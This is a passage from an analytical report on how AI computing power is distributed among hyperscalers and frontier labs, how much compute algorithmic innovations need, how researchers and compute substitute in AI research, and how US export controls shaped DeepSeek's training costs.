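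How much each of the five holds is less certain than their total. Nvidia says that its five largest customers provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, but it doesn't say how much each of them bought. Epoch AI infers each company's purchases from analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending. The chips that Google and Amazon designed are easier to attribute, because each company kept nearly all of its own until 2026. Part of the rise to 71% came from Google, whose stock of TPUs roughly quadrupled in 2025 while the world's stock of AI compute tripled.

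Ownership looks less concentrated when measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index than by the five companies' combined share of 71%. Google owns about 25% and Meta about 10%, which leaves 36% for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. However those three divide it, the index is between roughly 1,150 and 1,500, as long as none of them owns more than Google. American regulators consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

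A country's share of AI computing power depends on what one counts. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset and China about 15%. The American machines had the computing power of 850,000 H100 chips, compared with 110,000 for China and 50,000 for the European Union. But Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

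The 15% figure measures where machines are located, while the 5% figure, from nine months later, measures who owns the chips. Pilz and colleagues' small sample may also overrepresent Chinese machines. Their data put China's share at about 40% in early 2022, and they are unsure whether that peak was real. Epoch AI's figure leaves out computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Including these would raise it, but probably not to 15%. The United States has a clear lead on either measure, since the five hyperscalers, all American, alone own 71%.

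### Who uses the chips

In September 2026 Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute five frontier labs were using at the end of 2025, including compute for research, training and inference.

| Laboratory | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | OpenAI's figures for its electrical power |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
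| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | An OpenAI memo about Anthropic's power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mainly its data centres in Memphis |

The estimate of how many chips OpenAI uses is one of the better ones. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 0.2 at the end of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts the power into chips by assuming that OpenAI used the mix Nvidia was selling at the time. Starting from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion instead gives nearly the same result, 1.64 million chips.

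The range for Google DeepMind is wide because Google doesn't say how much of its compute the laboratory gets. Epoch AI calculates

5.0 million owned × 69% in operation × 46% for DeepMind ≈ 1.6 million.

The 46% could plausibly be anything from a third to two thirds. Meta's figure has the same weakness, since Meta also uses its chips to choose which posts and advertisements its users see. Anthropic's figure depends on a competitor's memo to its own investors. According to the memo, Anthropic had about three quarters of OpenAI's power capacity, but its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Rapid growth late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the gap, but so could an error in the memo.

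The five medians add up to 6.13 million. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, but buyers need time to install them. About 16 million were running if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| Share of the world's AI compute, end of 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers, by ownership | 71% |
| Five labs, out of 20 million sold | 31% |
| Five labs, out of 16 million in operation | 38% |
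| Five labs, out of 12 million in operation | 51% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, out of 16 million in operation | 18% |

The estimates for the labs count only chips in operation, so they should be compared with 16 or 12 million. Dividing by 20 million understates the labs' share. With 16 million, the five labs' combined share would be 27% if all of them were at the bottom of their ranges and 55% if all were at the top, though the estimates are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. The five labs therefore probably used between a third and a half of the world's AI compute. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, scientific models and other uses.

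The ranking of the labs by computing power may have changed in 2026. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $6.8 billion on cloud computing in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Anthropic would spend close to $40 billion in a year, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic also agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the first of SpaceXAI's Memphis data centres, which has the computing power of about 300,000 H100 chips.

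A single data centre can now hold more computing power than a whole company used a few years ago. In late November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's newer data centre in Memphis, at 1.1 million H100-equivalents, though another Epoch AI page lists 1.5 million. Even the lower figure is more than ten times what OpenAI used across all sites at the end of 2023.

### Chip suppliers and investors

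Far fewer companies make AI chips than use them. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of AI supply chains, the economist Piyush Akimitsu calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, for each stage of production.

| Stage | Index |
|---|---|
| Machines that print the most advanced circuits | 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins processors and memory | 8,100 |
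| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 |
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 |

The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Taiwan, mainly through TSMC, produces 92% of the most advanced processors, and a single firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging. Three firms make essentially all high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips fast enough to keep them busy.

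Akimitsu puts Nvidia's share of AI chips at about 86%. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia had sold just over 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, or about 65%. Epoch AI measures chips by speed, which gives the chips Google and Amazon make for themselves more weight than a measure based on sales revenue would. Nvidia's competition is also growing. Shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

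Akimitsu argues that concentrated supply threatens AI mainly because deliveries could fail, since most inputs make up so little of a chip's cost that a higher price hardly matters. The argument is convincing for a rare metal such as gallium but less so for memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that memory made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips in May 2026, up from 52% in early 2024. A sharp rise in memory prices would therefore make chips noticeably more expensive.

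The near-monopoly in packaging limits how fast total compute can grow, because buyers can't turn to another factory when TSMC's are full. It doesn't give one AI company control of that compute, because these suppliers can sell to anyone.

The money also comes from few sources. The five hyperscalers' capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, up from $140.6 billion in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). At that rate, they spend as much in half a day as the US government spent on AI research in all of 1988, adjusted for inflation. The comparison overstates current research spending, since some of the money buys warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and most of the rest pays for serving customers.

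Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected AI spending for the year at nearly $700 billion. If the trend of mid-2026 continued, their capital spending would soon exceed the cash their businesses bring in, and further growth in spending would require borrowing or drawing on savings. Few other companies could join them, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front.

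### How long the labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI points out that this can't last indefinitely, because a lab can grow faster than the world's compute only by using a larger share of it:

share after t years = starting share × (lab's yearly growth ÷ world's yearly growth)ᵗ

In Epoch AI's example, OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI compute. If their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples, their share grows by a third each year, doubling in 2.4 years and reaching 80% in 4.8. By then, little compute is left that the leading labs don't already use.

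| Starting share | Labs' yearly growth | World's yearly growth | Years until the share doubles | Years until it reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 20% | 4× | 2.6× | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| 20% | 3× | 2.6× | 4.8 | 9.7 |
| 38% (all five labs) | 4× | 3× | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The world's compute grew 2.6-fold over the most recent year that Epoch AI measured. The table shows that the date when the headroom runs out depends much more on the gap between the world's growth rate and the labs' than on either rate alone. With threefold growth at the labs instead of fourfold, the headroom would last about three times as long.

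Recent spending doesn't show which rate is right, because the amount of computing a dollar buys changes. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The performance of AI chips per dollar has improved by 49% a year since 2023, but the price of renting a GPU rose about 30% in the first months of 2026.

Once the labs can no longer increase their share of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's total. For the labs to keep growing fourfold a year, that total would have to grow fourfold too. With chips giving 49% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $7 trillion in 2029 and reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or roughly a sixth of the world's present economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI made the economy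 grow dramatically faster. Otherwise the growth of the labs' compute has to slow, though they would still get better chips and could keep improving their methods.

The example overstates how fast the world's stock of computing power will grow. If the stock tripled each year for 4.8 years, it would reach about 3.2 billion H100-equivalents. OpenAI's fleet used about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the end of 2025. Even if energy efficiency keeps improving by 34% a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found, that stock would need about 850 gigawatts, around a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. The world's growth will therefore probably slow before then, and the labs will either slow with it or use up their headroom sooner.

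They also can't easily get all of the remaining compute. By Epoch AI's median estimates, Google and Meta used roughly 1.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for search, advertising, recommendations and other internal products. These products earn a lot of money, so the two companies have little reason to give up the chips. Chinese companies own another 5% of the compute in operation. Together these make up about 15%, so a share of 80% would leave very little for anyone else.

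The labs' share of compute can rise without leaving less for everyone else. In Epoch AI's example, the share held outside OpenAI and Anthropic falls from 80% to 20%, but the total grows so much that everyone else ends up with 50 times as much compute as before. If the world's compute grows more slowly, they could end up with less than they had.

The formula is only arithmetic, but the forecast that the labs will take most of the world's compute could be wrong. Outside forecasts put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026, which implies about four times as much compute as a year earlier. If the world's total compute grows 2.6- to 3-fold over that year, their combined share should rise from 18% to between 24% and 28%. A share still near 18% at the end of 2026 would be evidence against the forecast, especially if it stayed there in 2027.

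AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) also predicted concentration, with the two or three largest companies each using 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. OpenAI had about 11% at the end of 2025.

The labs' growth could also slow to the world's rate while they still had plenty of room to increase their share, which would suggest that money or customers had run out before chips did. The rise in rental prices suggests otherwise, because it shows that the labs and other buyers are already competing for the same machines. If chip production sped up enough for the labs to keep quadrupling their compute without taking a larger share, Epoch AI would have underestimated how fast the industry can expand.

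## How much computing power new methods need

If a few frontier labs end up using most of the world's AI compute, researchers elsewhere can still improve the field's methods if they can do so on small machines. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined how much compute past improvements had taken. He studied 36 innovations that Meta used in its language model Llama 3 or the Chinese company DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. All concern pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in all the experiments reported in the paper that introduced it, and noted the peak speed of the hardware.

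| Innovation | Purpose | Total operations | Peak speed of hardware (trillion operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (2016) | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 23 |
| Transformer (2017) | Network design | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 85 |
| RMSNorm (2019) | Keeps numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 149 |
| ZeRO (2020) | Divides the memory that training needs among many chips | Negligible | 50,000 |
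| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up attention by moving less data | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2,540 |

About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible on eight H100 chips, and about half with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

The inventors of the transformer trained every model in their paper on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. Barnett's total of 4 × 10¹⁹ operations is nearly six times the 7 × 10¹⁸ for training a single transformer, because he also counts the variants they trained to test parts of the design. An H100 has a peak of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit format common in training. At 30% utilisation, one of these chips could repeat all the experiments in

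4 × 10¹⁹ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3) ≈ 135,000 seconds, or about 37 hours.

The P100 machine would have needed about 18 days at the same utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026) assume in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that such a chip rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At that price, the 37 hours would cost roughly $55 to $110.

Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations, because they only rearrange a calculation to give the same result faster. Researchers can check such a change without training a whole model, but they may need many chips at once. The tests of ZeRO, for example, used hardware with the peak speed of about 50 H100s. Given enough time, a researcher with one H100 could run the experiments behind the transformer but not those behind ZeRO.

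Among innovations that took a measurable amount of compute, the number of operations needed also rose, by about 2.5-fold a year (95% interval 1.9 to 3.4), while hardware speed rose about 2.1-fold a year. Computing per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of a typical set of experiments nearly doubled annually. But the training compute of leading models grew even faster, so the experiments needed less compute relative to the models they improved.

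If the trends continue, the median innovation of 2028 will take 10²⁴ operations and about 1,000 H100s. At 30% utilisation, those chips would need about 39 days and cost $1.4 million to $2.8 million to rent. This doesn't necessarily mean that good ideas are getting more expensive to find, because researchers tend to use whatever compute they have. A laboratory with 1,000 chips may train 50 variants of a model when ten would have been enough.

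Barnett's totals also leave out failed experiments, which papers rarely report, and the far more compute that later researchers may need to confirm that a method works in large models. For the transformer, the missing experiments would have to be enormous to change the conclusion. Even if its inventors had spent ten times as much compute on failures as on the published experiments, one H100 could run all the experiments in about 17 days.

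A bigger problem is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind leave many of their methods unpublished, so Barnett can't count an innovation that took a huge amount of compute and stayed inside one of these labs. He also leaves out post-training, including the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, for which developers have been using more and more compute. Because he counts every innovation equally, half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

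### What a method is worth at different scales

Researchers compare the value of methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance:

gain = compute with the old method ÷ compute with the new method.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) used figures from the original transformer paper to calculate how much the transformer improved training efficiency. The best earlier system for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ operations to train. A small transformer did at least as well after 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations, an efficiency gain of at least 23 times. A comparison of larger systems gave a gain of about 52 times.

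Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all improvements together made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They inferred this from the performance of hundreds of models, without measuring what each innovation contributed. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that the figure may be about ten times too high, because models with better methods also tended to use more compute.

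Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They started with a small modern transformer and undid one improvement at a time, such as the rule for adjusting the weights or the way the network represents word order. Each time, they measured how much more compute the network needed. Most of the improvements gave less than a twofold gain.

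They also compared the transformer with an LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time and was the standard design before 2017. In small models, all the changes they tested, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a combined 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain, so some of the changes presumably solve part of the same problem.

Gundlach and colleagues could not test everything. They took a gain of about 2 from other studies for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. They also included a factor of 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The combined gain is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which is 290 times smaller than the estimate of Ho and colleagues.

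Most of the gap could come from methods whose gain grows with the amount of compute. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and measured their loss, a number for how badly a model predicts the next token. Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 1.9 on their data, because nobody can predict text exactly. They found that the rest of the loss follows

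loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α),

where C is the training compute and A is a constant for each design. The exponent α was 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute improves the transformer faster. The transformer's gain over the LSTM then rises in proportion to

C^(0.093 ÷ 0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

where C is now the transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain about 2.4-fold. In the experiments themselves, the gain rose from 7.9 to 29 as the researchers demanded a lower loss.

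The other change that matters more at large scale is in how developers divide compute between a bigger network and more training text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into the network, so a developer with ten times as much compute would use about 5.4 times as many weights and 1.9 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for the same increase in compute. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling.

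Kaplan's rule and the Chinchilla rule agree fairly well for small models but not for large ones. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as typical of notable models in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a network with about 50 billion weights and 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens, and would match the performance of Kaplan's rule with 3.7 times less compute.

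Gundlach and colleagues, who revised their paper in 2026, put these estimates together for that amount of compute:

| Change | Gain | Doublings of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352× | 8.5 |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling | 3.7× | 1.9 |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 1.4 |
| All together | 3,360× | 11.7 |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data or tokenisers could explain part of the difference. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of this calculation because the evidence was too uncertain.

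The weakest part of this result is the extrapolation. The transformers in the scaling experiments had 1.6 to 29 million weights, and the LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million. Training the largest transformer took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations by the usual estimate, so Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to roughly 65,000 times as much computation. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total gain would be 485, and if it were 25% larger, the gain would be 35,860, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations.

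The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and nobody has put similar effort into large LSTMs. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022. The experiments themselves show the transformer's advantage growing with compute, so that finding is fairly convincing, but the figure of 3,360 is a rough guess.

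### Cheap to invent, valuable at scale

Barnett measured the compute needed to develop a method, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the compute the method saves afterwards, so their results are compatible. The transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ operations to develop and, according to the extrapolated figures, cut the compute needed for a typical notable model of 2023 several hundredfold.

This favours developers with a lot of compute, even when the inventors publish everything. Suppose one developer has 1,000 times as much compute as another, and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. By the formula above, the larger developer's gain is about 15 times the smaller one's. The larger developer's lead therefore grows from 1,000-fold to about 15,000-fold, measured by the compute LSTMs would need for the same results.

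Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total gain from better methods may be only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ operations. That is less than the 32-fold improvement in hardware that Moore's law would give over ten years. If so, a small developer would have benefited more from better chips than from better methods.

Experiments on small machines can also mislead researchers looking for new methods. Sanderson and colleagues tested several methods in small language models of two sizes. The methods they had classed as working best with a lot of compute did worse than the ordinary design in the smaller models and only caught up with it in the larger ones. A researcher who could train only the smaller models would have rejected these methods. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small. The transformer was easier to recognise as an improvement because it already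 had a large advantage in its first paper.

If the value of a method depends on compute, growth in compute can look like new ideas. If developers kept training the same design, a mixture-of-experts transformer, with more compute every year, their methods would appear to improve by about 63% a year compared with LSTMs, by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. The gain over ordinary transformers would stay at a factor of 2, so by that comparison the methods would not improve. Some of the progress that earlier studies attributed to ideas may therefore have come from the growth in compute.

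But the dependence on scale may itself be a result of what researchers were looking for. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest that researchers may have developed methods for large scales because compute was growing. They had little reason to look for methods that needed more compute than anyone had yet. They illustrate the dependence with an extreme model,

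capability = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. If A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100, and better methods add nothing. Doubling the compute raises capability to 400. Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that progress has favoured large scales, which seems too strong for models with at most 29 million weights. Barnett similarly expects that a shortage of compute would lead researchers to look for methods that work well on small machines. Export controls on chips offer a partial test of this.

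### Researchers and experiments

A laboratory that can't get more compute might hire more researchers, who could choose their experiments more carefully. How well this works depends on how easily people can replace experiments. In 1998 Hanson asked Moravec for a production function that would answer such questions, and Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate one. They used a standard form from economics:

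research effort = [γ × K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

K is the compute for research, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and a laboratory can make up for a lack of one with enough of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1 − γ).

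The table shows the research effort of a hypothetical laboratory that hires more researchers but gets no more compute. The two inputs have equal weights (γ = 0.5), and the laboratory starts with one unit of each, which gives it one unit of research effort.

| Researchers | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as many | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 times as many | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
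| 1,000 times as many | 1.0 | 2.0 | 32 | 330 |

With computing power held fixed, adding researchers can at most double output if σ is 0.5, but a thousand times as many researchers produce 330 times as much if σ is 2.58. The difference now matters in practice because AI systems do a growing share of research work, so the effective number of researchers could rise much faster than the number of chips.

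Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how labs responded to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that wants the most research for its money will use more compute per researcher, and the increase will be larger if compute can easily replace researchers. If the price of compute halves relative to wages, compute per researcher should rise about sixfold if σ is 2.58 and stay the same if σ is 0. The data had 27 observations, one per company per year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

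The first version of the model, which treats compute itself as the input, gave the estimate of 2.58. The second version, which instead uses the number of experiments a lab can run at the scale of a frontier model's training, gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

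The two versions conflict because compute got cheaper while experiments got more expensive. An invented lab shows how both results can come from the same data:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of one researcher | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of one unit of compute | 1 | 0.5 |
| Research compute, in units | 100 | 1,000 |
| Compute for one frontier-size experiment | 10 | 100 |
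| Frontier-size experiments the lab can run | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of one such experiment | 10 | 50 |

The price of compute halved, and the lab used ten times as much of it per researcher. From this, an economist would conclude that compute replaces researchers very easily, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 3.3. But the cost of a frontier-size experiment rose fivefold, and the lab still ran one for every ten researchers. If the economist measured experiments instead of compute, they would conclude that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

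The right measure of research input depends on whether researchers have to test their ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones. If an experiment on a small model is as informative as it was five years ago, the right measure is compute. If experiments must grow with the largest models to stay useful, as the work on scale-dependent methods suggests, the number of frontier-size experiments is a better measure. The answer probably differs between methods, since a faster way of doing the same calculation can be tested without a large training run.

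The data can't settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every lab used a third as much compute for research as for training every year, the ratio *The Information* had reported for OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier-size experiments the same for every lab and year, so in the second version, all the variation in experiments per researcher comes from headcount. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed. Their headcounts also include people who don't do research, and they pieced together many of the salaries from job advertisements and similar sources.

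### How labs divide their compute

Spending figures suggest that experiments take much more compute than that ratio implies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, based on reports of documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI called $3 billion of this "training", but most of it probably went to experiments and other preparation. Training the versions that OpenAI released or announced, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o3, cost only about $500 million.

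Denain and Wu found a similar pattern at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Compute spending on research and development | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

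The rest paid for experiments, models the companies never released, and artificial training data. These shares are rough. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final run could have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. Given the range of rental prices as well, the run could have cost between about $130 million and $1.2 billion. They are also shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of operations, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix errors or wait for the next run.

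In 2024, OpenAI spent about nine dollars on other research and development for every dollar it spent on final training runs. Whitfill and Wu's assumption implies only 33 cents. Their estimates of σ would not be affected if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor everywhere, but they would be if the true ratio changed. The ratio seems to have changed at OpenAI soon after the period their data cover. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run of GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5.

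The labs' budgets also give some evidence about the value of experiments. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a lab divides its money well, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If a lab spends a third of its research budget on salaries and two thirds on experiments, 1% more researchers would add about 0.33% to research effort, and 1% more experiments would add about 0.67%. This works only for small changes, so it can't show what would happen if the number of researchers rose a hundredfold and compute stayed the same.

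AI systems that do research also make the two inputs harder to separate, because a lab can use the same chips to run experiments or to run AI researchers. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI expected extra researchers to help even without extra experiments. But the share may have been tiny at first, so this is only weak evidence that σ is above zero.

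### Experiments that could settle the question

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 estimates inconclusive. They say it is still unclear whether labs need more experimental compute as they train larger models. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) describes the available estimates as ranging from no substitution to easy substitution. For his model of AI-driven research, he takes a value of 0.61 from earlier work and considers values from 0 to 0.83.

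Tadepalli finds that learning the exact value of σ would remove only about 2% of the uncertainty about whether AI research could accelerate without more chips or people, while learning how fast AI systems become more efficient would remove 45%. His model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers and leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for experiments holds them back, so his result doesn't mean that experiments are unimportant.

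In the most direct test that Cunningham and colleagues propose, a lab would randomly vary how many researchers and how much compute each team gets, then compare the teams' progress. This would avoid the main weakness of the historical data, which is that wages, chip prices and model sizes all changed together. But it would be expensive, since some teams would get much less compute than they could use. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of the number of people, though the results might not apply to human researchers, who have different strengths.

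The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much compute, or both. But in the first table of σ values, doubling the researchers raises output 1.3-fold if σ is 0.5 and 1.5-fold if it is 2.58, and few managers could tell these apart. They could still recognize a σ close to zero, because the extra researchers would then add nothing. To distinguish the other cases, managers would have to judge a tenfold increase in researchers, where the corresponding figures are 1.8 and 4.6, but few have seen their team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same.

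## Developers with limited computing power: China since the export controls

Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China. This is the closest thing to an experiment on the effects of scarce compute, but it is flawed because Chinese developers obtained many of these chips anyway and could learn from American competitors that had no shortage.

The first export controls required a licence to sell China any chip that was both very fast and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links, and sold it in China until October 2023, when the US government dropped the link-speed condition and so restricted the H800 too. In 2025 the government approved sales of the H200, which belongs to the same Hopper generation as the H100. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia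 H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge later pressed his staff to speed up the approvals. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products in its third quarter of 2026 but has since stopped shipping them. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's export-control agency, BIS, extended the rules to Chinese companies that use American chips remotely, through data centres in other countries (BIS, 2026).

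### What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 cost

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek-AI, 2024) describes training it on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 H800s.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
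| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

At these figures, the whole job would have kept the 2,048 chips busy for about 57 days.

The $5.6 million is an assumed rental price for the final training, and DeepSeek says it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries. The post-training looks especially cheap because V3 learned some of its reasoning from another DeepSeek model, and the table doesn't include training that model. If V3's final run took the same share of spending on research compute as final runs did at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, DeepSeek would have spent roughly $25 million to $58 million on research compute in total. This estimate is rough because the three companies' shares cover all their models over a year.

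In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it built by training V3 further with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. DeepSeek later said this extra training cost $294,000 and used 512 H800s. That figure excludes the much larger cost of training V3.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 are plausible, though some people have doubted its figures. In 2025, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* compared the reported total with a prediction of about 2.5 million GPU-hours, based on standard formulas and V3's size. DeepSeek would not have needed a large secret cluster for the final training run, though it could have used one for experiments.

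Sanderson and colleagues compare V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on H100s, 11 times as many, and performed about as well or worse. Most of that difference comes from the design of the model. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. With six operations per weight and token, the totals are

V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

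Llama: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training Llama took about 11.5 times as many operations and about 11 times as many chip-hours as training DeepSeek's model, so Meta and DeepSeek both got roughly 340 trillion useful operations per second out of each chip. Mixture-of-experts saved DeepSeek the most computing, but Google researchers had published language models with this design in 2017, long before the export controls. A shortage of chips therefore can't explain the design's invention, though the shortage may have given DeepSeek a stronger reason to use it.

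### Getting more out of the H800

DeepSeek's engineers still had to keep 2,048 chips with slow links as productive as Meta's H100s. For example, they did most of the matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed.

Eight-bit numbers cover a small range. In the format DeepSeek chose, the largest possible number is 448, and anything below about 0.001 becomes zero. If a table contains the number 4,480, a program has to divide the whole table by ten to fit it in, so every entry below about 0.01 becomes zero. DeepSeek's program instead scales numbers in small groups, of 128 for the data passing through the network and 128 × 128 for the weights, so that an extreme number affects only its own group.

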